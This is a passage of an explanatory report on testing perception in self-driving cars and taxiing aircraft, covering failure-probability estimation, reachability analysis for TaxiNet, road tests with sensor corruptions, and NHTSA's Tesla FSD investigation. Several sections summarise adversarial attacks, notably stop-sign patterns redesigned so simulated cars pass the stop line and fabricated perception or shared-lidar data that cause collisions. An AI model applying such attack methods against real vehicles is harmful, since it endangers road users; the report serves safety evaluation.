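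The added objects don't account for all of this. Sun and colleagues split the laws into 82 possible violations, and Apollo committed an average of 7 on roads with no added objects, 13.25 with one object and 19.75 with seven. The overload may also depend on the computer. The researchers ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines, kept the average delay of Apollo's modules below 0.1 seconds and repeated each failure at least three times, but they don't rule out effects of the test set-up.

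The placement rules are a better realism check than asking ten people, because anyone can apply them and get the same answer. But they cover only where objects stand. The bins are free models from an online store, and the camera images come from the simulator, so a real camera might record something quite different. The rules may also allow arrangements that nobody would choose.

A similar rule for shadows would be that some object must cast them. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier attack that caused segmentation errors by projecting shadow-like patterns. Because it requires special equipment, it belongs with attacks on the camera rather than with natural lighting. The rule for the sun is the strictest, since the place, date and time fix its position. In London, for example, the sun never rises more than about 62 degrees above the horizon. Checking the sun's position this way would have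 caught the impossible glare setting in the stop-sign simulation described earlier.

### From possible to probable failures

An image can be perfectly realistic and still almost never occur. To know how much a failure matters, an engineer has to weight it by how often its conditions arise:

failure probability = sum over conditions of (share of driving in that condition) × (failure rate in that condition).

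Worst-case tests leave out the first factor, and this can change the result. Suppose two networks have to recognise stop signs, and a failure means missing a sign.

| Condition | Share of driving | Network A fails | Network B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Rain | 5% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Low sun | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Dense fog | 0.1% | 40% | 10% |

Network B would do better in a worst-case test, because it fails at most 10% of the time in any condition. But network A misses fewer signs overall, 0.05% compared with 0.12% for network B. Nearly four fifths of network A's failures happen in fog, so a manufacturer could avoid most of them by disabling self-driving in fog. On a coast where dense fog makes up 1% of driving and clear weather correspondingly less, network A misses 0.41% of signs and network B 0.21%, so network B is the better choice there.

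Conditions such as visibility vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) write it in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* as

failure probability = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx.

Here s(x) is a score that reaches zero when the network fails on input x, 1[…] is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is how likely the input is. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that this probability of failure is more informative than whether any error exists. It is zero if there are no errors, and otherwise it measures how likely we are to meet one. But a probability of zero doesn't guarantee that there are no errors, because a single bad image among infinitely many has a probability of zero, and an attacker could still use it.

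### Searching for the most likely failure

An optimiser can search for the most likely failure instead of the most damaging change. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to lidar, which records the surroundings as a cloud of points. Rain removes some points, shifts others and adds false ones where the laser hits a drop.

The researchers took 123 recorded scenes of clear-weather driving, each 20 seconds long, and added rain with a physics-based program. At each time step, the search picks a random seed, which determines which points the rain affects. The reward for that step is log p, where p is the probability of that disturbance. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence has the highest total. A large penalty applies if the scene ends without a failure. The search tries many sequences and spends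 more effort on opening steps that have led to high total rewards.

A simpler test on one vehicle shows what this does. Here every lidar point on the vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing, so the probability of losing a particular set of n points out of m is

p = 0.1ⁿ × 0.9^(m − n).

Each extra lost point makes the disturbance nine times less likely. The search found a failure that needed only 15 lost points, all in the same time step. The system then estimated that the vehicle was facing almost the opposite way and predicted that it would drive in that direction. An adversarial attack on the detector removed 112 points. If the same points were available to both, the attack's disturbance was less likely by a factor of 9⁹⁷, or about 10⁹².

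In the rain tests, a failure meant losing track of a vehicle, misplacing it by more than 2 metres, or mispredicting its position by more than 15 metres. With rain of 20 to 40 millimetres an hour, the search found failures in 51.2% of the scenes, compared with 25.1% for random sampling with the same number of attempts. With rain of 5 to 15 millimetres an hour, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. The adversarial attack, which removed points without imitating rain, succeeded in 69.1% of scenes, but Delecki and colleagues consider its disturbances unlikely to occur in the real world.

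In one scene, the rain made a neighbouring car that was accelerating straight ahead appear to turn into the test car's lane. The researchers suggest this could cause unnecessary hard braking. They worked with recordings, so the test car could not brake in response.

The search was designed to find failures and found one in about half of the scenes, so these percentages are not failure rates. The probabilities describe how the rain scatters points, and the study does not weight them by how often it rains that hard. The other drivers in the recordings also behaved as people do on dry roads.

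Even the most likely failure may account for little of the total probability of failure. If a vehicle has 100 lidar points, each with an independent 10% chance of disappearing, the most likely single outcome is that none disappears, but this happens only about once in 38,000 times. Exactly ten disappear 13% of the time, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them. Similarly, most of the failure probability may come from a huge number of individually less likely sequences, which a search for the single most likely one doesn't count.

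### How many trials are enough?

The direct way to estimate a failure probability is to sample conditions as they occur in use and count the failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials.

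The trials have to be independent, and neighbouring images are nearly identical, so the three million images that TaxiNet processes in 83 hours don't count as three million trials. Three million separate 30-second runs would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years of taxiing without a break. Chakraborty and Bansal needed 6 seconds to simulate each run. At that speed, one computer would take about seven months to simulate them all, and the result would be the failure rate only in the simulator.

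The trials also have to include enough dangerous weather. If dense fog makes up 0.1% of driving, three million random trials contain about 3,000 in fog. Even if none of those fail, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is still 0.1%. It is more efficient to test each condition separately, with extra trials in the dangerous ones, and then combine the results using the formula above.

Webb and colleagues estimate much rarer failures with a method called multi-level splitting. It starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the tenth that come closest to failing. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then repeatedly makes small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that take it further from failure than the cut-off for that tenth. It then keeps the closest tenth of the new group and repeats the process until failures are common. If this takes six rounds and 30% of the final group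 fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million. Each further tenfold drop in the failure rate takes one more round, whereas random sampling needs ten times as many samples.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated. Splitting found a violation of all 172, while ten billion random samples found none for the eight properties with the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling. The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters.

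In the image tests, however, Webb and colleagues treated every pixel change within the budget as equally likely, so they measured the share of these small changes that cause an error. A failure rate for real roads would instead require a p(x) that describes real weather, traffic and lighting. They also say the closest error may matter more than the average when there is an effective adversary. Their method stops and reports zero once its estimate falls below a chosen probability, so it can miss errors that PGD would find.

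Worst-case search and sampling can also work together. Suppose an optimiser finds that a network misses a stop sign in London when the sun is 4 to 5 degrees above the horizon and within 2 degrees of the road's direction. Random tests could easily miss such a narrow case. The search alone doesn't show how rare it is, but the manufacturer can work that out from an almanac. On a road that runs due west, the sun meets both conditions on about a dozen evenings a year, near the equinoxes, for about six minutes each time, which adds up to a little over an hour a year before subtracting cloudy evenings. This covers only the failure that the optimiser found, so the manufacturer still needs random trials to put a bound on the ones it missed.

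## When a prediction error becomes a system failure

A perception network's failure rate is how often that component fails. To work out how often the vehicle would fail, a tester also has to know which of the network's errors the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. The size of an error is a poor guide to whether the vehicle can tolerate it.

### Three metres, eleven metres

Suppose TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly but overstates the aircraft's distance to the right of the centreline by a constant 3 metres. As with the 1.8-metre error described earlier, the aircraft settles to the left of the line, here by 3 metres. That breaks Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement, but the aircraft stays on the runway, 7 metres from the edge. With a constant error of 11 metres, the aircraft would settle a metre beyond the edge. If it starts on the centreline, it leaves the runway after about 13 seconds.

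Now suppose the 11-metre error changes sign with every image. At ten images a second, each estimate turns the aircraft's nose by about 0.8 degrees and the next one turns it back. The aircraft stays within about 10 centimetres of the centreline, although every estimate is wrong by 11 metres.

If the errors are random, with a typical size of 11 metres and each independent of the last, the aircraft typically wanders about a metre to either side. It takes several seconds to respond to a change in steering, so its path depends on an average over dozens of estimates, in which independent errors mostly cancel. An error caused by fog or a misleading painted line doesn't cancel, because it lasts for many images in a row.

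### The backward reachable tube

The aircraft's position and heading matter too. In the earlier example, an aircraft 9 metres out with its nose pointing 14 degrees outwards stayed on the runway with correct estimates but not with a 6-metre error. A backward reachable tube is the set of all starting states from which the aircraft, under its own network and controller, leaves the runway within a set time. Each state consists of a distance from the centreline, a position along the runway and a heading.

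Chakraborty and Bansal compute the tube in three steps.

1. They lay a grid over the states, with 101 values for each of the three quantities, or about 1.03 million states in all.
2. At each grid state, they render the camera image in the flight simulator, run the network and controller on it, and record the turn rate.
3. They work backwards from the time limit to find the smallest margin the aircraft will have on each run.

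In simplified form, the third step is

V(x, t) = min[ l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) ].

Here l(x) = 10 − |distance| is the aircraft's current margin in metres, which is zero or negative once it has left the runway. The state x′ is where the aircraft will be a moment Δt later, given the turn rate from step 2. At the time limit, V equals l(x). Computing V backward from there to time zero gives the smallest margin at any point in the run, and the tube contains every state whose smallest margin is zero or less.

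The tube needs only one rendered image per grid state. Simulating a ten-second run from every state, at ten images a second, would take 100 images per state, or about 100 million in total. The whole tube computation took 6.5 hours, while Chakraborty and Bansal estimated that separate runs would take two months or more.

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) extended the method to morning, evening and night, each with clear and overcast skies. Every added condition multiplies the size of a grid, so they trained a neural network to approximate V instead, which makes the edges of the resulting tubes approximate too.

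The time limit also affects which starting states a tube includes. The study's limit was 10 seconds. An aircraft that starts on the centreline with a constant 11-metre error takes 13 seconds to fail, so a tube with that limit would not include its starting state. The aircraft would enter the tube about three seconds into the run.

### Failures in daylight that disappear at night

Most of the unsafe states are near the edges of the runway, especially where the nose points outwards. Some of these states would be unsafe even with perfect estimates. For example, an aircraft 9.8 metres out and pointing 10 degrees outwards can't turn in time. To isolate the network's effect, Chakraborty and Bansal also computed a tube for an aircraft whose estimates are always correct. The tube for the aircraft using the network was larger, particularly near the edges, where the camera records only a small part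 of the runway and the network's errors are large. The camera is on the right wing, so it has a better view of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline, and the aircraft fails from fewer states on that side.

One group of unsafe states was less predictable. On a clear morning, an aircraft that starts 110 metres along the runway, to the right of the centreline with its nose pointing outwards, can steer off the runway. Along its path, the network mistakes a painted strip at the side for the centreline. From the same state at night, the aircraft taxis safely because the strip is too dark to mislead the network.

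Chakraborty and Bansal tested this explanation by covering the strip in the morning images with a patch of runway colour, and the aircraft completed its run. They also blended the strip into a night image at different brightnesses, and the error in the distance estimate fell as the strip got darker. These tests are strong evidence that the strip caused the failure. Random simulation would have needed 145 runs on average to produce one such failure.

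Darkness also causes failures. At 190 metres along the runway, an aircraft that starts near the left edge succeeds in the morning but fails at night, when the centreline is too faint for the network to locate. Night was not harder than day 80 metres earlier on the same runway. Overcast skies made little difference, probably because the images are averaged into a few large boxes before the network processes them.

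### Detecting failures before they happen

A vehicle can't compute a tube while moving, but it can run a second network trained on one. To test a simpler signal, Chakraborty and colleagues labelled an image as a failure whenever TaxiNet's prediction error exceeded a threshold. But the aircraft taxied safely from some states with large errors and left the runway from some with small errors, and changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. The researchers also trained five versions of TaxiNet and measured how much their estimates disagreed, but all five gave similar wrong answers for some unsafe states.

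They then used the tubes to label images automatically, counting an image as a failure if the state it was rendered from lies inside the tube. They trained an image classifier on 240,000 of these images, which showed three runways in the morning and at night, and tested it on evening images of the same three runways and two new ones.

Recall here is the share of failure images that the detector flags. Missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm, so the researchers used another 40,000 images to set the alarm threshold, aiming to miss at most 0.5% of failures. Mean recall rose from 98.0% with an ordinary threshold to 99.2%. An earlier version, described in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), had a recall of 90% to 97%.

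The tradeoff is more false alarms. Mean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%, and it was only about 71% on one of the new runways, in San Francisco. Recall there was 99.9%, so nearly all the mistakes must have been safe images that the detector flagged. The statistical guarantee behind the threshold also depends on new images resembling the ones used to set it, and evening images from an unfamiliar runway do not. For instance, the detector missed some failures on a runway with yellow lines because none of its training runways had them.

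An alarm is useful only if the aircraft can respond to it. In one version, the controller switched from the camera to a simulated GPS with typical errors of 1 metre and 1 degree, which made the tube much smaller. In another, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image, which reduced the unsafe share of the states from 25.75% to 14.83%. The system could process 25 images a second, so stopping from taxiing speed would take 20 seconds and 50 metres. This gentle braking may be why more than half of the unsafe states remained.

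Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained TaxiNet on images from inside the tubes, with the correct distances and headings as labels. The volume of the tubes fell by 20%. On another runway the average prediction error fell by 10%, though the retrained aircraft failed from some states where the original had succeeded. All these results come from a flight simulator.

### Seventy-two corruptions on a real car

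In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) made a similar comparison on a public street. They applied 72 synthetic corruptions (41 for camera images and 31 for lidar), first to recordings and then to live sensor data from a moving Volkswagen Passat.

The car had two separate driving systems. One used a network to compute the steering angle directly from camera images. The other used conventional software to group lidar points into objects and plan a path around them. The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly blocking the lane. The car drove shortened versions of it at 20 km/h. For each corruption, the researchers started at the highest severity and tried lower ones only if the car failed.

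Offline, they measured how much each corruption changed the steering angle, as a mean squared difference in radians. The rank correlation between this error and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Some corruptions were badly out of order:

| Camera corruption | Average offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too erratic to set off, at four of five severities |
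| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Steered too far in a turn, at the three highest severities |
| High-pass filter (keeps only fine detail) | 0.10 | Collision at the highest severity, after 96% of the route |

The ranking also counts all failures equally. A car that drives normally for most of the street and then hits a parked car is more dangerous than one that can't set off. Snowflakes ranked first offline, but the high-pass filter caused the more dangerous failure.

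One likely reason for the mismatch is that failures clustered in a few places, such as a turn in the middle of the route, after which the car tended to drift into the parked vehicles. An average over 3,840 recorded images gives little weight to the few taken there.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also listed the five worst combinations of corruption and severity by offline error and the five worst by failure rate, and no combination appeared on both lists. This is weaker evidence than the correlation, though it sounds more damning. The 119 road tests covered about as many combinations, so each had roughly one run and either failed or didn't. Many combinations must have tied for the worst failure rate, so the five listed depend on how the ties were broken.

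For lidar, the offline measure was the share of objects that the software still detected after the corruption. It correlated less strongly with the failure rate, at 0.40, although two of the five worst combinations appeared on both lists. One type of random noise left 96% of detections intact on average, yet the car failed at all three severities. The car completed the route under a corruption that thinned out the points, even though only 74% of detections remained. During the runs, parked cars sometimes vanished briefly from the system's output. The researchers suggest that even such brief gaps could cause a collision or prevent the planner from settling on a path.

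The road tests left out the image corruptions that took too long to compute, including synthetic fog and rain. The fog took 288 milliseconds per image, nearly nine times the 33-millisecond limit.

### Retraining for mud, glare and raindrops

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the camera network. They added one corrupted copy of each training image, with a randomly chosen corruption and severity, and kept the original steering angle as the label. They drove the full route three times with each network in each of several real conditions.

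| Real condition | Original network, runs completed | Retrained network, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is unusually direct evidence that training on synthetic corruptions can help in real conditions, even when the corruptions are crude. The original network failed 11 of the 12 runs in difficult conditions, and the retrained one failed none. But 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, by the same 95% bound as before. The comparison also has no control network given the same amount of extra training on ordinary images. The retrained network stayed closer to the reference path in normal conditions too, so some of the improvement may have come from more training.

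The raindrop results show how testing with the same corruptions can mislead. Synthetic raindrops did not stop the original network even at their highest severity, but real ones stopped it in all three runs. The real tests used a longer route, which could account for part of the difference. Still, someone relying on the synthetic test would have concluded that raindrops were harmless.

The study covers one car on one street at 20 km/h, and the camera network had been trained on the same street. The results concern natural conditions and sensor faults rather than adversarial perturbations, because the corruptions were not optimised against the network.

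### Altered stop signs and braking distance

Published attacks on stop signs usually report the share of images in which a detector misses the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether these misses would make a car drive past the stop line. They printed signs from three published attacks, placed them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4. For each stretch of about 5 metres, they measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign. They then ran a simulated car at 25 to 35 miles per hour and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at those rates.

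The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of images on average, and the most effective attack did so in 71%, but the car still stopped every time.

It did so because of a tracker, the software that links detections in successive images into one object and predicts where that object will be next. A typical tracker accepts an object after a few detections in a row and drops it only after several consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign with probability m in each image, independently, the chance of R misses in a row is

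mᴿ.

With R = 6, this is 4.7% when m = 0.6 and 89% when m = 0.98. The tracker therefore removes nearly all the effect of an attack that works in 60% of images, but little of the effect of one that works in 98%. The memory in the commercial cars described earlier has a similar effect.

The misses must also occur around the distance at which the car has to brake. At 30 miles per hour, with firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 15 metres to stop. In one of the tests, the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of images between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign in time. Hiding the sign at 40 metres didn't help the attack, because the car didn't yet need to brake, and hiding it at 5 metres would have been too late.

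A car that brakes less firmly has less room for error. At 35 miles per hour it needs about 20 metres to stop with firm braking, but 36 metres at a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared. One attack on the detector YOLOv5 hid the stop sign in 12% of images at 20 to 25 metres, but in all images beyond 35 metres. When Wang and colleagues repeated the simulation with the same perception errors but gentle braking, this attack made the car pass the stop line in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting, and in 50% with another that drops objects sooner. With firm braking, it never succeeded with either setting.

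Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take the whole car into account. Earlier methods had optimised each pattern over a wide range of sign sizes, treating all sizes as equally likely. But a sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so it doubles as the car goes from 40 metres to 20, and again from 20 to 10. At constant speed, the first doubling takes twice as long as the second, so the new method gives small sizes correspondingly more weight. It also ignores distances too short for the car to stop, and those so long that the detector would miss even an unaltered sign.

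Redesigning the attack on YOLOv5 raised the share of images with a missed sign from 41% to 62%. The share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose from 0% to 10% at 25 miles per hour, 80% at 30 and 100% at 35. Across all the redesigned attacks, the share of runs in which the car passed the line rose by an average of about 70 percentage points.

A published T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian from a detector caused collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, without any redesign. So the zero result for stop signs depends on the pattern, speed, tracker and brakes, and does not show that physical attacks in general are harmless. The simulation also favoured the tracker by deleting detections independently, whereas a real detector that misses a sign in one image is more likely to miss it in the next.

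### A rover with noise on its images

The success rates given earlier for the noise patches of Sohail and colleagues count how often the simulated rover left its track. The search for those patches measured only changes in steering on stored images, an open-loop stand-in for closed-loop failure.

Much of the patches' effect did not require a clever search. When the researchers placed patches at random and kept the most promising, the median success rate was 54%, compared with 70% for the best version of the search. The patches could cover almost 10% of the image and stayed in place for the whole run, so they resemble dirt on a lens more than a faint change of 8/255.

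Sohail and colleagues tried 60 of the perturbations on the physical rover, and by their counts 43 made it leave the track. The simulation had missed a third of these failures, but the two tracks differed. The simulated one was a large oval, while the real one had tighter turns and left less room to recover. A prediction error that the simulated rover could correct on a long straight might well have sent the physical rover off the track.

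### Collisions with nearly perfect perception

Wang and colleagues showed that a car can tolerate a detector that misses a sign in most images of it. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, found that a car can crash even when its perception is almost perfect. They changed the list of detected vehicles that a simulated car's tracker and planner received, without altering any images, and searched for the smallest errors that would cause a collision.

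The search begins by deleting one vehicle from the list for the whole run. If this causes a collision, the search shortens the period of missing detections from both ends as far as it can with the car still crashing. It then makes random changes, restoring some of the missing detections with slightly wrong positions or angles. It keeps a change only if the car still crashes and the perception score has gone up.

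The score was the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure that combines missed and false detections with errors in the position, angle and other properties of each box. In a left turn across traffic, the search found a collision with one missed detection, 389 correct ones and an average position error of 6 centimetres. These detections scored 0.98 out of 1. In most of the collisions the researchers found, the score was higher than a real detector's score on 99% of the scenes on which they had evaluated it.

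Tracking can make small errors like these worse. If a vehicle's reported position shifts a further 5 centimetres in the same direction in each of ten images a second, a tracker that estimates speed from successive positions will be wrong by half a metre per second. After one second the position is wrong by only half a metre, but the planner may have already decided from that speed that the vehicle will be clear of the junction in time. Sadeghi and colleagues noticed that some of their attacks shifted the boxes step by step in this way.

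A planner-aware metric weights perception errors by their likely effect on driving. The standard score does not distinguish between a detector that misses a vehicle in every tenth image of 200 and one that misses it in 20 consecutive images. At ten images a second, a tracker that retains undetected objects for one second would keep the vehicle through the scattered misses but lose it during the two-second gap. One planner-aware metric therefore gives half its weight to the standard score and half to a penalty for the longest continuous gap in detection.

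The metric better reflects how detection errors affect the tracker, but high scores didn't rule out collisions. When the search maximised the new score, it replaced long gaps with small position errors, and most of the resulting collisions scored higher than any scene in the real detector's evaluation. A metric that accounts for one way errors cause crashes can still miss others. The tubes for TaxiNet avoid this problem because their labels depend only on whether the aircraft leaves the runway, but they require a simulator and a system with few state variables.

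These collisions may be very rare. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had adjusted the system until 100 random samples of realistic errors caused no collision in any scenario. When they added small random changes to the errors found by the search, most of the collisions soon disappeared, while the perception score stayed high, so the dangerous combinations of errors seem to occupy small, isolated regions. They could not estimate the total probability of these combinations, and they did not look for camera images that would make a detector produce such errors.

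### When sensors disagree

Other sensors can correct a camera's error if the vehicle gives them enough weight. A common way to combine two distance estimates is to average them, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is its expected error. Suppose the car in front is 20 metres away, the radar measures this correctly, and the camera network outputs 40 metres. If the system expects errors of 1 metre from the radar and 4 metres from the camera, the camera gets a seventeenth of the weight and the combined estimate is 21.2 metres. If it expects errors of 1 metre from both, the combined estimate is 30 metres, which could delay braking dangerously. Expected errors measured on clear days may be far too small for a camera in fog or under attack.

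In a network that learns to combine its sensors, nobody sets these weights explicitly. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a driving simulator. They disturbed the camera images but left the lidar and other sensors untouched. One of their three attacks added images of non-existent objects within a budget of 4 or 8 brightness steps. The other two imitated the blur caused by sound waves shaking the camera's stabiliser and the coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%, so the intact sensors did not compensate for the damaged images.

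It is hard to tell from the score how dangerous that was, because the score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each incident, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A 99% drop could mean nine collisions, or a car that stopped for good after 1% of the route. The tests also used a single route of 1,130 metres. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that produce written reasoning, reports that if a model already drives badly, an attack can prevent one kind of incident by causing another. A lower count for one kind therefore doesn't mean safer driving.

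Additional data can also introduce errors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines cars that share lidar data with each other. In the paper, false shared data made a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane appear to be out of the way. In 4 of 10 simulated runs, the car braked late, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst run, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left, about 60 centimetres from the other vehicle, and would have needed about 3 metres to stop even with firm braking.

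## What the record of real crashes shows

A car that relies on cameras alone has no other sensor to correct their errors. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching its cars from cameras and radar to cameras only. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how the camera-only system performs in glare, fog and dust.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

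Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving such systems to NHTSA, and four of these reports led the agency to open a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had FSD engaged when it entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

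On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage at which it gathers evidence on whether to seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. Investigators are also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. It is now more specifically a failure to detect that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver. Tesla had introduced its degradation detection system for this purpose when it started to drop radar. In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD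 lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

If that account is right, the detector and the warning failed together. A driver who gets an early warning can brake even if the detector has lost the car in front, and a missing warning does no harm while the detector still tracks that car. A warning one second before impact is nearly useless because a driver who takes one second to react has no time left to brake.

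The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, about 15 minutes before sunset. (NHTSA dates it 28 November, perhaps because it used Universal Time.) Two vehicles had collided and blocked a lane, and two people had got out of a third to direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y hit the third vehicle and one of the helpers, and a 71-year-old woman died. A state police spokesman, quoted in *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, said the police did not charge the Tesla driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. Glare had also contributed to the first collision.

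The low sun therefore impaired the human supervisor and may have impaired the cameras at the same time. A faint adversarial perturbation affects only the network, so an attentive driver could still see the road and brake. Glare is the harder case in this respect because it can keep both the system and the driver from seeing the road.

The nine crashes provide little evidence about ordinary rain or darkness. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. Yet detectors did worst at night in the tests on real photographs.

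### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Fortune (2024) reports that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. The company began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which suggests the other six would have happened anyway.

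In April 2025, Tesla also announced direct photon counting, which NHTSA describes as a claimed "breakthrough" that eliminates degradation from glare. If the method gives the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, it could preserve contrast that processing would discard, but it could not recover a road line from pixels that had already reached the sensor's maximum. Outsiders can't check the claim, because Tesla asked NHTSA in a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) to keep the marked contents of its presentation on the method secret.

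Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla has changed the cameras on older vehicles and is still working with regulators. Because Tesla settled, no trial will establish what caused the crash.

The agency's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 questions. One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether various public statements are accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

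Other NHTSA questions resemble the tests described in earlier sections. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and requests the visibility or fog density where Tesla has it. It asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test its visibility software, and how many correct and false alarms the software produced. It also asks what Tesla has done to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this made the software miss more real hazards, a trade-off that TaxiNet's failure detector also had.

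On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas that it had opened in 2022. It did so because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closure does not establish whether the cars braked for objects that were not there or for some other reason, so I class the cause as unknown.

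Tesla's answers to the 24 questions were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crash data, the alerts and "Radar Saves Us". The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced. The crashes look like perception failures that the supervising drivers did not correct in time, but the agency has not made a final finding.

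### Perception, planning or the driver?

The causes of two fatal crashes in March 2018 are clearer because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates accidents, published full reports on both.

In Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, steered into the paved wedge between a motorway lane and an exit. It accelerated and hit the barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. The NTSB attributed the steering error to limitations in the software that processed the camera images. It also found that the driver contributed to the crash by not responding, probably because of a game on a mobile phone. The steering error resembles the one TaxiNet made in simulation when it mistook a painted strip for the centreline. This Tesla still had radar, but its collision-warning system gave no alert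 and its automatic emergency braking did not operate.

In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. Its sensors, which included cameras, radar and lidar, first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from more than 100 metres away. The software then classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the category changed, the software discarded the record of earlier positions, so it never detected that the pedestrian was crossing the car's path. The human operator had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

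Perception, prediction and the human operator all contributed to the Tempe crash. The system detected something at the pedestrian's position several seconds before impact, so a test that checked only for that would have recorded a success. The fault was in how the system used its detections, which a search for pixel changes that hide a pedestrian would not have tested.

Most cases are less clear. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD after 58 incidents in which Teslas ran red lights, drove on the wrong side of the road or broke other traffic laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reports. A car that runs a red light may have failed to recognise the light, which would be a perception failure, or recognised it and gone anyway, which would be a planning failure. To tell which happened, engineers would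 need the video and the system's internal outputs from each run, not just the incident count. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that Tesla twice obtained more time to deliver its crash data.

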